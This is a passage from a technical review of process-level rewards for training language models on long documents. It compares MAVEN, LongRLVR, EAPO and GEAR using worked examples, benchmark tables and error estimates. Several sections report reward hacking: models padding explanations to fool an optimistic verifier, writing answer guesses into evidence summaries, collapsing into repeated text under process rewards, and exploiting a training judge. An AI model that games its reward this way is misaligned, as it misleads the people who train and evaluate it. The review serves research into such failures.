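where F \ i is the memory without passage i. This is positive only if the two passages are worth more together than separately.

### Two passages that help only together

Suppose a question needs two passages, and the verifier's loss on the right answer is 2.0 with one or neither of them and 0.5 with both. V is then 0 until the model has both passages, when it rises to (2.0 − 0.5)/2.0 = 0.75.

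The first addition has an immediate gain of 0 and the second 0.75, although both were equally necessary. Hindsight credit corrects this because removing either passage from the final memory would reduce V from 0.75 to 0, so each gets a credit of 0.75. The first addition receives 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, and the second receives 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.48. A link between them receives 0.75 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.75.

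Other situations give different rewards:

| Situation | First addition | Second addition | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both passages needed, both found | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Both passages needed, one found | 0 | – | – |
| Either passage is enough, both kept | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Either passage is enough, one kept | 0.48 | – | – |

If the model then adds a distractor that raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.8, V falls to 0.60. If the model later drops the distractor, the addition earns 0.6 × (−0.15) = −0.09 and the removal earns +0.15.

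The second row of the table shows that MAVEN doesn't fully solve sparse rewards. If only the complete set helps, a model that finds three of four passages gets no reward for them. LongRLVR would give it a reward of about 0.08 even with a wrong answer, which can matter a lot in a group where every answer is wrong. In practice the verifier's loss probably falls more gradually, since a passage that identifies the right person or company rules out many answers. But Gao and Marttinen discard questions for which a single passage provides more than 80% of the full set's value, so their training set is weighted toward questions whose passages depend on each other.

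### What MAVEN achieved

Each cell gives the score before training, after training with an outcome reward and after training with MAVEN:

| Model | LongBench v2 | LongReason | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.9 / 32.0 / 36.6 | 49.3 / 49.5 / 55.6 | 81.1 / 81.9 / 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38.0 / 38.8 / 43.5 | 65.5 / 66.3 / 71.6 | 79.6 / 79.9 / 85.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.7 / 43.5 / 48.8 | 81.6 / 80.9 / 84.5 | 85.4 / 84.8 / 91.1 |

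MAVEN beat the outcome reward by 2 to 6 points in all nine comparisons. The outcome-only models didn't use the memory format, which could explain some of the gain. But a version that used the same format, with rewards for the answer and for selecting labeled passages, still scored 3 to 4 points below MAVEN on LongBench v2, so the separate rewards for each action seem to help.

Gao and Marttinen also removed parts of the reward when training Qwen2.5-14B. Removing the reward for additions lowered the LongBench v2 score most. The model kept fewer of the needed passages without the reward for links, and it kept the most distractors without the reward for removals. Scoring every action by the final memory alone also did much worse than the full method.

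The tests of the reward weights are less convincing. They used 120 LongBench v2 questions, which gives each score a sampling error of about 4.5 points, so the best settings may have scored highest partly by luck.

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, tested the value of separate credit more directly, with a model that searches Wikipedia. Their evidence score was the share of annotated evidence that each search found. The average answer score was 51.3 with only an outcome reward, 52.6 when they added the evidence score to the rollout's total reward, and 54.3 when they gave it only to the search that found the evidence. When they shuffled the credit among searches from different rollouts, the average fell to 52.2. These searches return short passages, but the comparison keeps the questions and the evidence score the same, which comparisons between LongR and MAVEN can't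 do.

### Passages that merely contain the answer

A passage can make the right answer more predictable without supporting it. For example, a verifier may well assign a higher probability to "3 channels" after reading the question about channels and then the MrBeast passage. If the passage halves the verifier's loss, the reward for adding it is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.38. The reward for a passage that properly supports the answer and cuts the loss by three quarters is 0.48.

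How often this happens depends on the documents. *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) examined 20 questions for which a search program had returned passages containing the right answer, and in 30% of cases the passages provided no evidence for it. The sample is tiny, but such passages are probably common when the answer is a year, a small number or a well-known name.

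MAVEN's training data partly avoids the problem. When Gao and Marttinen add distractors to multi-hop questions, they discard any that contain the right answer. They built the 150 questions for measuring distractor use the same way, so those measurements don't show how the model handles distractors that do contain it. They also tried a version in which the verifier chooses among the right answer, several similar wrong ones and an option to abstain. This raised the LongBench v2 score only from 43.5 to 44.1, and it wouldn't fix the MrBeast case, because the passage also makes "3 channels" more likely than "4 channels".

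Even a crude signal can be useful, however. Huang and colleagues also tried rewarding a search for returning a text that contains the right answer. The average score was 53.5, only 0.8 points lower than with annotated evidence. The difference was larger on MuSiQue (27.2 compared with 28.8) and 2WikiMultihopQA (59.3 compared with 62.8). This makes sense because the first passages needed to answer a multi-hop question often don't contain the final answer.

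A model could also write the answer into the evidence. MAVEN prompts the model to summarize each passage it adds, and if the verifier reads this summary, the model can raise its score by including a guess. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by giving the scorer only the question and the original documents. With this reward for useful searches, a 7-billion-parameter search agent scored 4.8 points higher than with an outcome reward, and a 3-billion-parameter agent scored 1.0 point higher.

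Rewarding a model for giving sufficient evidence can also encourage it to include unnecessary evidence. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. A program could calculate exactly which features of the request mattered. When the reward depended only on whether the cited features were sufficient, the reward reached 0.94, while the true quality of the explanations fell from 0.73 to 0.67. In one example from late in training, the model cited eight features when three decided the outcome. MAVEN is less prone to this problem because it scores each addition separately. A passage that changes nothing scores 0, which is below average whenever other additions help.

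### When the verifier already knows the answer

Evidence can't reduce the loss much if the verifier already predicts the answer well without it, and good evidence may even increase the loss. In *IG-Search*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking when the Eiffel Tower was completed. With random documents, the model's loss on "1889" was 0.18. With a passage dating the construction to 1887–1889, the loss rose to 0.42, probably because the passage included another year.

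MAVEN's formula would magnify this effect because it divides by the original loss. If the loss without evidence were also 0.18, V would be (0.18 − 0.42)/0.18 = −1.33. The clip function would limit the immediate gain to −0.3, but the model would still lose credit for finding the right passage.

Liang and colleagues ignore any change in loss smaller than 0.5. Without this rule, their search agent's average accuracy fell from 43.0% to 41.6%. When they compared the real documents with no documents, as MAVEN does, average accuracy was 40.3%, the same as without the evidence reward. They attribute this result to the difference in input length. The problem may be smaller for MAVEN, which compares additions with other additions for the same question, so part of any shared bias cancels out.

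When Gao and Marttinen replaced their verifier with Qwen2.5-7B, the LongBench v2 scores changed by at most 0.2 points. This is mildly reassuring, but both verifiers are Qwen models and may well have learned many of the same facts.

LongR has a related problem with familiar text. If the verifier has nearly memorized a passage, L(s) is already low, so even the right quotation from a famous speech could earn little reward.

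### Lucky guesses under LongR and MAVEN

Take the previous section's group of two grounded right answers, two lucky guesses and four wrong answers, and suppose each rollout quotes or adds one passage. For LongR, let good quotations score 0.86 and irrelevant ones 0.61. For MAVEN, let a good addition earn 0.48 and a useless one 0. MAVEN multiplies the advantages of additions by 0.5 and those of answers by 1. A lucky guess then gets these advantages:

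| Tokens | Answer reward only | LongR | MAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passage | +1.00 | +0.88 | −0.29 |
| Right answer | +1.00 | +0.88 | +1.00 |

LongR makes little difference, because the answer is worth 2 points and a good quotation earns only 0.25 more than a bad one. MAVEN penalizes the useless addition but still rewards the answer in full. Its answer check is also lenient, since any response that contains the right answer passes.

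MAVEN may also do little to make the model consult the document. The advantages of additions average to zero within each group, so the model learns to make better additions, but the evidence rewards don't make it more likely to add evidence instead of answering immediately. When a famous fact is easier to remember than to find, MAVEN would still slightly favor answering from memory, unlike LongRLVR and EAPO. The worked examples at the start of training may prevent this in practice by making the model add evidence almost every time.

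### Penalizing copied distractors

LongR rewards the model for copying from the document, but too much copying can be harmful. *Copy Less, Ground More* measured how often sequences of words in a model's reasoning also appeared in its input. With 64,000-token inputs, Claude Opus 4.5 copied 30% of its three-token sequences and Qwen-3.5-Plus copied 71%. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 55% to 64% of arithmetic problems correctly when less than 40% of its ten-token sequences were copies. Above 40%, its accuracy fell to 11% and eventually to zero. The pattern also held among problems of similar difficulty. Copying may be partly a symptom, since a model that can't find the relevant facts may keep transcribing the text.

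The paper's remedy is GEAR (Grounding Evidence-Aware Reward), which doesn't use a verifier but requires labels for the right passages. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + 0.1\,O_{\text{key}} - 0.3\,O_{\text{dist}}$$

where R_acc is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. O_key is the share of the response's three-token sequences that appear in the right passages, and O_dist is the share that appear in the rest of the document. Sequences that appear in both don't count as distractors.

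For the natural-language questions, a program picks one to three short chunks of a document, and a language model writes a question that can be answered from those chunks alone. All other text counts as a distractor. GEAR therefore shares LongRLVR's problem of incomplete labels and may even penalize a valid quotation.

The averages over five benchmarks with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens were:

| Model | Untrained | Answer only | Answer and key passages | GEAR |
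|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 70.2 | 61.9 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 65.6 | 73.4 | 71.2 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.5 | 75.3 | 72.9 | 77.4 |

On LongBench v2 alone, GEAR's lead over the answer reward was about 2 points for each model, which is close to the sampling error.

Rewarding overlap with the right passages made all three models worse unless there was also a penalty for distractors. *Copy Less, Ground More* argues that this happens because the model can increase the overlap by copying everything. But the overlap is a share of the response, so copying distractors should usually reduce it. Repeating the right passages would increase it, and would also explain why the 35-billion-parameter model's reasoning on RULER doubled from 2,808 to 5,727 tokens while the share it copied hardly changed. With the penalty, its reasoning shrank to 2,066 tokens, and the share it copied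 fell from 36% to 27%.

GEAR only slightly reduces the reward for a lucky guess. If 20% of each response overlaps with the right passages when the answer is grounded, and with distractors when it isn't, a grounded right answer gets a reward of 1.02 and an ungrounded one gets 0.94. In the group from the previous example, the lucky guess would still get an advantage of +0.92. This difference matters more on questions that the model always gets right. If all eight answers are right and half of them are lucky, the lucky ones get an advantage of −1 and the grounded ones get +1, instead of all getting zero.

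## Whether process rewards lead to grounded reasoning

Process rewards are mostly proposed as a way to improve grounding, but most of the evidence for them is about accuracy. For example, Guan and colleagues report that EAPO scored 57.9% on SEAL-Hard, compared with 53.8% for GRPO, and conclude that rewarding evidence stops the model from using its memory as a shortcut. But the 4.1-point gain could equally come from better reasoning or better guesses.

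In the four-option example from the third section, the same gain in benchmark accuracy can come from more grounded reasoning or from better guessing. A fifth of the rollouts are grounded, and 80% of those are correct. The rest are guesses, of which 25% are correct, so overall accuracy is 36%. Accuracy rises to 40% if the grounded share grows to about 27%, or if the grounded share stays the same but the model gets better at ruling out options and 30% of its guesses are correct.

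### Reading the evidence behind correct answers

The most direct evidence comes from a human check by Guan and colleagues. They randomly picked 100 questions that both the EAPO model and the GRPO baseline had answered correctly. Without knowing which model had written each response, three annotators judged whether the quoted evidence alone gave sufficient and logically sound support for the final answer. On average they said yes for 97.3% of the EAPO responses and 92.6% of the GRPO responses.

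The share of unsupported answers therefore fell from 7.4% to 2.7%, a drop of nearly two thirds. In a sample of 100, though, this is only about five questions. If we treat the two sets of responses as independent, the difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so it could be chance. Reliably detecting a difference this large would take about 340 questions per model. A paired comparison would need fewer, but Guan and colleagues give only the averages.

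Using only questions that both models got right makes the comparison fair, because neither model has a harder set, but it also excludes most of the lucky guesses. Suppose two models properly solve the same 50 questions out of 100 and guess among four options on the other 50. Each gets about 12 of those right by luck, so guesses make up 20% of its correct answers. If the guesses are independent, both models guess right on only about 3 of the 50, and guesses make up 6% of the answers in the joint set. Models trained from the same starting point probably guess alike, so the real figure would be between 6% and 20%.

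The joint set also leaves out every question that only EAPO answered correctly. Those answers matter most here because they would show whether EAPO's extra accuracy comes from evidence or luck.

The 92.6% for GRPO is also hard to interpret. The annotators judged an evidence block from both models, so the baseline must also have quoted evidence before answering, and a model that answers freely might do worse. The check didn't include the untrained model, so outcome training could have raised or lowered the rate. The annotators were not asked whether the quotations occur in the document or whether they include unnecessary text, so a model could do better on this test just by quoting more.

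In Guan and colleagues' count of mistakes on LongBench v2, evidence errors fell from 17.7% with GRPO to 13.5% with EAPO, and reasoning errors fell from 20.7% to 15.4%. They argue that better evidence also prevents mistakes in the reasoning that follows. That is plausible, but a reward for evidence should reduce evidence errors the most, and reasoning errors fell slightly more in proportion. Together, the two kinds of error fell by 9.5 points, while accuracy on the parts of LongBench v2 they tested rose by only about 4 points. If the analysis covers the same questions, other mistakes must have become more common.

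### Comparing the evidence with labeled passages

Every 50 training steps, Gao and Marttinen tested which passages Qwen2.5-14B kept in its final memory. They used 150 new questions from the three usual multi-hop datasets, with the needed passages and distractors labeled. They measured evidence sufficiency, the share of needed passages that appear in the final memory (recall), and distractor retention, the share of the final memory that consists of distractors.

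With MAVEN, evidence sufficiency rose above 85%. Rewarding the model for selecting the labeled passages also raised sufficiency substantially, but that model kept more distractors. MAVEN's result is good evidence that it changes which passages the model selects, because the training reward came from the verifier and the test used labels. Chen and colleagues' recall curves are weaker evidence because they measure the rewarded quantity on the training questions.

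A model with 85% recall can have all the evidence it needs for fewer than 85% of the questions. If it finds each needed passage independently with probability 0.85, it has the complete set for 72% of questions that need two passages and 52% of those that need four. The comparison with outcome-only training is also a little unfair, because all the models had to list passage identifiers for the test and the outcome-only model had never practiced this.

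The averages also combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show how many correct answers were ungrounded. Finding that number would require the four counts from the second section, which split answers by correctness and by whether the evidence was sufficient.

Evidence and accuracy didn't always improve together. When Gao and Marttinen increased the weight on additions, evidence sufficiency kept improving, but accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain point. Similarly, the gain from Chen and colleagues' evidence-only reward faded.

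These measurements cover different parts of the definition of grounding:

| Measurement | Questions | Sufficiency | Necessity | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human check (Guan and colleagues) | 100 that both models got right | Yes | No | No |
| Labeled passages (Gao and Marttinen) | 150 new multi-hop questions | Partly | Partly | No |
| Recall during training (Chen and colleagues) | Training questions | Partly | No | No |

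### How large the accuracy gains are

Even the accuracy gains vary a lot between studies. LongRLVR rewards the model for selecting the right passages, and so does one of the baselines in Gao and Marttinen's study. Here are their scores on LongBench v2:

| Study | Model | Outcome reward | With reward for selecting passages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 | 36.2 | +3.8 |
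| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 32.4 | 38.6 | +6.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-14B-1M | 39.8 | 46.5 | +6.7 |
| Gao and Marttinen | Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 33.0 | +1.0 |
| Gao and Marttinen | Qwen2.5-14B | 38.8 | 40.1 | +1.3 |
| Gao and Marttinen | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.5 | 44.6 | +1.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B allows the closest comparison because both studies trained it. Its scores in the two studies were within half a point of each other both before training and after training with an outcome reward, so the results diverge only when training includes the evidence reward.

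The two setups differ in several ways:

| | LongRLVR | Gao and Marttinen's baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 46,000 synthetic | 3,000 from LongRLVR's data and 6,000 multi-hop |
| Questions per update | 512 | 16 |
| Updates in one pass | About 90 | About 560 |
| Evidence score | F2, mostly paid only for right answers | F1 |
| Role in the study | The proposed method | A method to beat |

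It could matter that LongRLVR trained on five times as many questions, that its evidence score favors recall more, or that it was probably tuned more carefully than a baseline would be.

Chance is another possible explanation. On the 503 questions of LongBench v2, a gain of 1.0 to 1.3 points is only five to seven questions, while 3.8 points is 19 and 6.7 points is 34. The sampling error of a gain depends on how often only one of the two models is right. If that happens on 20% to 30% of the questions, the sampling error is 2.0 to 2.4 points. Gao and Marttinen averaged three evaluation runs, which reduces the randomness from the model's responses but not from the choice of questions in the benchmark.

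So none of the baseline's three gains on LongBench v2 alone is distinguishable from zero. But the baseline also beat the outcome reward on LongReason and RULER with all three models, by 0.7 to 2.2 points, so a small real benefit is likely. The two studies' gains for Llama-3.1-8B differ by 2.8 points, which could easily be chance. The differences are larger for the Qwen models, but the studies used different Qwen models.

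The full MAVEN method gained 4.6 to 5.3 points over the outcome reward, about as much as LongRLVR gained in its own study. These similar gains don't show that the two methods are equally good, because the reward for selecting passages added only about one point in Gao and Marttinen's setup.

Document length gives an indirect clue to whether these gains come from better search. If they do, they should be larger on longer documents, where the evidence is harder to find. These are the gains over an outcome reward on the three length groups of LongBench v2:

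| Method and model | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongRLVR, Llama-3.1-8B | +5.5 | −0.5 | +9.3 |
| LongRLVR, Qwen2.5-7B-1M | +8.4 | +6.5 | +1.8 |
| LongRLVR, Qwen2.5-14B-1M | +7.3 | +6.6 | +6.5 |
| MAVEN, Llama-3.1-8B | +3.1 | +4.2 | +7.7 |
| MAVEN, Qwen2.5-14B | +3.4 | +5.3 | +5.8 |
| MAVEN, Qwen3-30B-A3B | +4.1 | +6.2 | +5.6 |

MAVEN fits the prediction fairly well, since its gain was smallest on the short documents for every model. LongRLVR doesn't fit it here, although its lead grew with length on RULER-QA. The long group has only 108 questions, so each of its scores has a sampling error of four to five points and the pattern is only suggestive.

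### How often the scorers are wrong

A process reward is limited by the accuracy of the judge that assigns it. Guan and colleagues tested their judge by having it pick the best of six sets of evidence. It was right 69% of the time at first and 74% after 60 steps of training. Picking at random would be right 17% of the time, so the judge clearly recognizes better evidence, but even after training it missed the best set about a quarter of the time. Some of these misses may be harmless, because the set it chose could be nearly as good.

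The test defines the best evidence crudely, as the set of quotations with the highest ROUGE-L recall against evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted with access to the answer. Recall doesn't penalize extra text, so a long set of quotations has an advantage over a short, precise one. Some of the judge's improvement could therefore come from choosing longer sets more often. The five-point improvement is also small, equal to ten questions if the test used all 200 MuSiQue questions in LongBench.

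In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) manually checked a random sample of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct's solutions with correct final answers. A substantial share contained faulty steps, and the share was larger for harder problems.

They then tested process reward models on 521 solutions from ProcessBench that reach the right answer through a faulty step. These solutions are the mathematical counterpart of ungrounded correct answers. The models had to find the error:

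| Process reward model | Source of the step labels | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Sampled continuations | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human annotators | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Continuations and a judge, where they agree | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Continuations and a judge, where they agree | 66% |

These percentages count every solution equally. The averages that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues report give the seven easiest solutions as much weight as the 259 hardest, which makes some weak models look better. The best model in this test missed a third of the errors, though newer scorers may well do better.

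Labels from sampled continuations did worst, as one would expect, since a continuation can recover from a faulty step.

Tests that check only final answers can hide such a weakness. On ProcessBench as a whole, a model trained on 860,000 solutions with labels from continuations scored 40.1, one trained on the same solutions with labels from a judge scored 46.5, and one trained on 264,000 solutions labeled by humans scored 56.5. When the same models had to pick one of eight solutions and only the final answer counted, the order was reversed, with average scores of 65.9, 65.3 and 64.9. These differences are small, but the reversal makes sense because a test of final answers doesn't penalize a scorer for tolerating faulty steps.

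This matters for work on long documents, where researchers mostly compare evidence rewards by benchmark accuracy. The reward that leads to the highest accuracy may not be the one that recognizes evidence best.

Some process scorers also seem to have become answer checkers. In four of the models that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues examined, more than 40% of responses received their lowest score on the final step, which usually contains the answer. EAPO's judge can't check the answer directly because it never receives it. But Guan and colleagues retrain the judge on scores that agree with the correctness of the answer, which also pushes it toward scoring by whether the answer is correct.

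Zhang, Zheng and colleagues got better labels by keeping only solutions where the continuations and the judge agreed on the error's location. About 40% of the data remained, and training on it worked about as well on ProcessBench as training on all of the judge's labels. EAPO's filter lacks a second check on the evidence itself. A list of the right passages for some of the training questions could provide that check.

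### What happens when a model trains against the scorer

A scorer that works well on ordinary responses may fail once a model is trained to maximize its scores. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested this in mathematics by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different process reward models, with and without a reward for the final answer. When they used two earlier types of process reward model without the answer reward, the process score rose quickly while accuracy fell. The responses became very long and consisted almost entirely of repeated text.

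Their own process reward model estimates h_t, the probability that step t goes wrong if all earlier steps were right. The reward for the step is

$$r_t = \log(1 - h_t)$$

The rewards add up to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is right. Each reward is zero or negative, so a model can't raise its total by adding steps. Ten steps that each have a 5% chance of error lower the total by about 0.5. If training instead added up positive step scores, ten repeated steps with a score of 0.95 each would raise the total by 9.5.

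The average scores over six mathematics benchmarks were:

| Training reward | Average |
|---|---|
| Final answer only | 43.7 |
| Standard process reward model only | 36.9 |
| Process reward model trained to rank steps, only | 36.6 |
| New process reward model only | 48.5 |
| New process reward model and final answer | 49.7 |

A process reward can be worse than none. The two older process rewards scored about seven points lower than the answer reward alone. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 questions each, so small differences mean little, but a gap this large is harder to dismiss.

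Methods for long documents are less likely to collapse like this because they all still reward the answer. LongRLVR also scores the evidence against a fixed list, while EAPO is at greater risk because a judge assesses the model's quotations. Training against a judge of written reasoning can improve how the reasoning looks without improving the reasoning itself. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues used a different judge for the final evaluation of MEMENTO after their model exploited its training judge in early experiments.

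A good test would track the training score alongside an independent measure of evidence quality. Gao and Marttinen's diagnostic comes closest, since it compares the model's memory with labels throughout training. EAPO's only independent measure of evidence during or after training is a human comparison of finished models. That comparison gives no sign that EAPO's evidence had become worse than the baseline's, but it can't show whether the judge's scores had started to rise faster than the evidence's real quality.

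### When step-level credit rewards luck

More detailed credit can also create new lucky guesses. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that take many actions to complete a task, such as doing chores in a simulated house or buying products in a simulated shop. An earlier method, GiGPO, finds situations that several rollouts share and compares how well the rollouts did afterward.

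In one example, eight rollouts reach the same situation. Seven take action A, and six of them succeed. One takes action B and also succeeds. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so each success gets an advantage of +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65. The average advantage is −0.05 for action A and +0.38 for action B. GiGPO therefore favors B after a single try, although an action with only a 50% success rate would produce the same result half the time.

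The same thing could happen with passages. Suppose seven rollouts quote the passage on the Indian channel and six of them answer correctly, while an eighth quotes the passage on MrBeast and is right by luck. If training scored each quotation by the share of correct answers that followed it, the MrBeast quotation would score higher.

Li and colleagues found that situations with such uneven samples grew from 9% to 28% of all shared situations during training. As the model settles on one action, it tries the others only occasionally. Their remedy, called ECPO, moves the estimated success of each action toward the mean of the group:

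$$\tilde{\mu}_u = \frac{n_u\,\bar{G}_u + \kappa\,\mu}{n_u + \kappa}$$

Here n_u is how often action u occurred, Ḡ_u is its average result, μ is the group mean and κ is 2. The estimate for B falls from 1 to 0.92, while the estimate for A rises only from 0.857 to 0.861. A second step reduces the credit when rollouts that took the same action had very different results.

The first step has little effect in this example. ECPO divides by the spread of the estimates, which has also shrunk, so the adjustment only lowers B's advantage from +1.40 to +1.34. The second step cuts it to +0.03 because the choice of action explains only 2% of the variation in results. But in their experiments, Li and colleagues also set a minimum weight of 0.5 for situations that occur late enough in a task. With that minimum, B's advantage would be +0.67, which is more than under GiGPO.

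ECPO still worked better. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, success rose from 87.5% to 92.7% on the household tasks and from 64.6% to 71.9% on the shopping tasks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were only 1.1 and 2.3 points. Some of the benefit may come from giving every use of an action the same advantage, so that one failure of a good action no longer receives a large penalty. The gain was smallest on answering questions with a search engine, the task closest to working with long documents. There, the simple average over seven datasets rose by 0.7 points.

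The evidence scores in LongRLVR and MAVEN mostly avoid this problem because they don't depend on whether the rollout answered correctly. MAVEN has a related weakness because it compares removals only with other removals, and a group of eight rollouts may contain very few of them. If there are two, the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1 before weighting, whether their rewards differ by 0.3 or by 0.001.

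### Evidence cited and evidence used

None of the measurements so far shows whether the model used the passages it selected. Gao and Marttinen warn that the record of evidence their model produces may not faithfully explain its answer. To find out whether a model used the passages, an experimenter has to change the document and run the model again.

One option is to delete the cited passage, such as passage 129 in the bond question. If the model still gives the right total of $32.4 million, it may have recalled the total from memory or found the same figures elsewhere in the filings. To rule out the second explanation, the experimenter has to remove every copy of the figures. If the answer changes, the cause may be randomness in the model's responses. Deleting an unrelated passage of the same length shows how often the answer changes anyway.

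Altering the passage is more informative because it predicts a particular new answer. If the discount in passage 129 rises from $7.5 million to $8.5 million, the total should rise from 32.4 to 33.4. The possible results suggest different explanations:

| Answer after the change | Passage cited | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 33.4 | The altered passage | The answer depended on the passage |
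| 32.4 | The altered passage | The model recalled the answer and only cited the passage |
| 32.4 | Another passage | The model found the original figure elsewhere |
| Another number, or none | Any | The model noticed a conflict or made a mistake |

A model is very unlikely to produce 33.4 by chance. On a yes-or-no question, it could easily guess the altered answer, so the test works best when many answers are possible. The change also has to be believable, unlike Fang and colleagues' replacement of a city with Mars.

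The experimenter also needs to measure how often answers change when an unrelated passage is altered. If altering the cited passage changes 60 of 100 answers and altering an unrelated one changes 10, then about 50% of the answers depended on the cited passage, with a standard error of nearly 6 points.

MAVEN's hindsight credit also depends on deleting passages, but it tests whether a passage helps the verifier. A high credit therefore doesn't show that the trained model used the passage.

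The published evaluations of EAPO, LongRLVR and MAVEN don't include a deletion or alteration test of the trained models. The nearest result is Khan and Bhuyan's test with planted wording, in which search agents trained with outcome rewards moved their citations about as often as the model they started from. Process rewards might do better, because a model that practices finding passages may come to rely on them more. But they might only teach the model to attach the right passage to an answer it already has, since a correct citation earns the same reward either way.

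Running an alteration test on the same model before training, after outcome training and after process training would help to settle this. Reliably detecting an increase in dependence from 85% to 90% would take nearly 700 questions for each version of the model, even without allowing for answers that change at random. The test would still use much less compute than training, because each question takes only a few extra responses.
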